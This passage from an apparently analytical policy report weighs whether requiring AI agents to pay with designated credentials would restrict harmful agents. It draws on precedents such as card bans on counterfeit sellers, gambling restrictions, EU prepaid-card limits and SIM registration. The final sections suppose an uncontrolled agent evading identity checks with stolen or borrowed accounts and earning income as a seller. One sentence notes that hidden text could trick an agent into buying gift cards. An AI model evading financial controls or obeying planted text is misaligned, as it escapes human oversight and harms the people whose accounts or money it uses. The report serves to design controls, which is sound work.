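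Some of these defences hurt the sellers. One medicines operation started asking new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, and a person who advertised for it complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Software sellers that tried PayPal and Bitcoin could not sustain their businesses on those payment methods.

The study shows whether the researchers could buy something, but it doesn't measure how much total sales fell. Some sellers may also have refused the researchers because they recognised a test purchase. The study is still much stronger evidence than the American gambling figures because it combines test orders, complaint dates and the sellers' own messages. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, similarly found that undermining payments to services that attack websites for a fee limited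 what those services could do and made accepting payments riskier for them.

### Anonymous prepaid cards and SIM cards

Compulsory SIM card registration and the European Union's limits on anonymous prepaid cards both apply to the user, so they resemble a rule for agents more closely. There is much less evidence on their effects.

The EU tightened its limits on anonymous prepaid cards in its Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, which member states had to apply from January 2020. Issuers must identify the holder of any prepaid card that stores more than €150, and an anonymous card can't be used for an online payment of more than €50. National supervisors enforce these limits on issuers. Acquirers must also refuse anonymous cards from outside the EU unless the cards meet equivalent standards. The EU was worried that terrorists could use anonymous cards to pay for travel and supplies.

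No public evaluation seems to have measured whether the limits reduced terrorism or fraud, or how many users switched to cash, cryptocurrency or cards in other people's names. The limits are easy to enforce because the issuer always knows whether it has identified a cardholder. But they still allow small harmful payments, as would a law that required agents to use designated credentials only above a certain amount.

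Many countries require mobile operators to record the identity of anyone who buys a SIM card and to disconnect unregistered numbers. Mexico introduced such a rule in 2009, partly to stop anonymous extortion calls, and repealed it three years later. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote in 2013 that a policy assessment had found the rule did not help prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. Operators pay for registration, so the GSMA has an interest in that conclusion, and crime in Mexico was changing for many other reasons at the time.

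The weakness of SIM registration is clear even without good statistics. The operator checks who buys the card but can't see who uses it afterwards. A criminal can steal a registered phone, pay someone else to register a SIM, or use a foreign one, and police then trace the call to a person who didn't make it.

### Why some restrictions worked better than others

Three conditions help explain the differences. For a restriction to work, few firms must provide the service it covers, the target must find that service hard to replace, and the enforcer must be able to recognise the target.

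| Target | Firms that could provide the service | How hard it was to replace | Whether the enforcer could recognise the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of counterfeit software | A few banks willing to take the risk | Very hard once complaints followed every new account | Yes, through test purchases |
| Sellers of unlicensed medicines | A few banks willing to take the risk | Costly, but most found another bank | Yes, although false codes and checks on buyers made it harder |
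| American online gamblers | Many gambling sites and several e-wallets | Easy while private sites stayed open | The companies yes, individual players rarely |
| British gamblers who used credit cards | Many banks and lenders | Easy for anyone with a debit card | The card yes, the source of the money no |
| Anonymous SIM users | Every mobile operator, and anyone willing to lend a name | Fairly easy | Only the registered owner |

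The comparison between software and medicines is the most informative, because the researchers studied both in the same way, on the same card network and over the same years. Both kinds of seller depended on a few banks, and test purchases could identify both. The difference was mainly persistence, though the medicines trade was also larger and more profitable. Having few providers is therefore not enough to make a restriction work if the target can still move among them.

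Judged by these conditions, requiring designated credentials looks like a poor way to restrict harmful agents in general. Thousands of banks and other firms issue cards and accounts, a user may already have several, and most issuers can't tell that an agent is paying.

### Labels for sellers and labels for payers

A category code and an agent's mark both label a payment so that a bank can refuse it. But the code describes the seller, and sellers are easier to label than payers.

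Every business that takes cards has a category code. A gambling site has to obtain a false code to hide what it does, and its acquirer risks large fines if Visa finds out. An AI agent can go undetected without falsifying any label, just by using an ordinary card.

Investigators can also test a seller by buying from it. A regulator could similarly sign up with a commercial agent provider as an ordinary customer, ask the agent to buy something from a test shop, and check whether the payment was marked as made by an agent. This would be a cheap way to enforce a duty on providers, but it would not find an agent that a fraudster runs for himself, because he has no reason to accept customers.

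Losing an account harms a seller much more than losing a card harms a buyer. Banks that serve risky sellers commonly hold back 10% of each seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller that takes $1 million a month could therefore have about $600,000 at risk after six months, and it may need weeks to find another bank. A person whose bank cancels one card can often pay with another the same day.

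Sellers also depend on payment methods their customers will use. A shop selling counterfeit software needs thousands of strangers to pay it, and few of them would have learned to use Bitcoin in 2012 for a cheap copy of a program. An agent needs only one seller who accepts its money for each thing it buys, so stablecoins are more useful to a harmful buyer than Bitcoin was to the software sellers.

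An issuer could combine the two kinds of label, using the agent's mark and the category code to block agents' payments to gambling companies. But the codes are too coarse for some purposes. The British ban leaves out lottery tickets from grocery shops because those shops have a grocery code. Similarly, if hidden text tricked an agent into buying gift cards at a supermarket, the payment would look like a grocery purchase.

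### Which precedents fit which harmful agents

The gambling companies are the best guide to case A, in which a registered provider's agents malfunction. British operators applied the credit card ban on time, and the listed companies left the American market before any bank had to block them. A well-known agent provider has as much to lose, so it would probably obey a designation law just as quickly. It would likely make mistakes early on, as with the miscoded gambling companies, but a cooperative provider would correct them.

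None of the precedents tested an emergency halt. Each restriction was meant to last, and closing an account after a complaint about a counterfeit seller took up to a month. A bank can revoke a token much faster. The precedents support the idea that honest providers would mark their agents' payments, but they don't provide evidence of how well a sudden halt would work.

In case B, where a user directs the agent to do harm, the closest parallels are the British gamblers with serious problems and the sellers of medicines. Both had strong reasons to continue and a way to do so, which is why the share of spending that a fraudster can replace matters so much. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that the merchant account a fraudster needs if he takes card payments from his victims is a better target than his agent's spending. That account would be much harder to replace than the card his agent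 uses to rent servers, and acquirers can close it without knowing whether he uses an AI agent.

SIM registration and the limits on prepaid cards are the closest parallels to case C, in which no one controls the agent. An identity check can keep such an agent from getting a card or account directly, but the agent could steal one or get one in someone else's name, as criminals do to get around SIM registration.

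An uncontrolled agent that tried to earn money would also be a seller. To accept cards, it would have to pass an acquirer's checks and keep its merchant account open, which even experienced criminals found difficult. That could limit its income more than a designation law would limit its spending, unless its customers agreed to pay in stablecoins or it worked through someone else's account.
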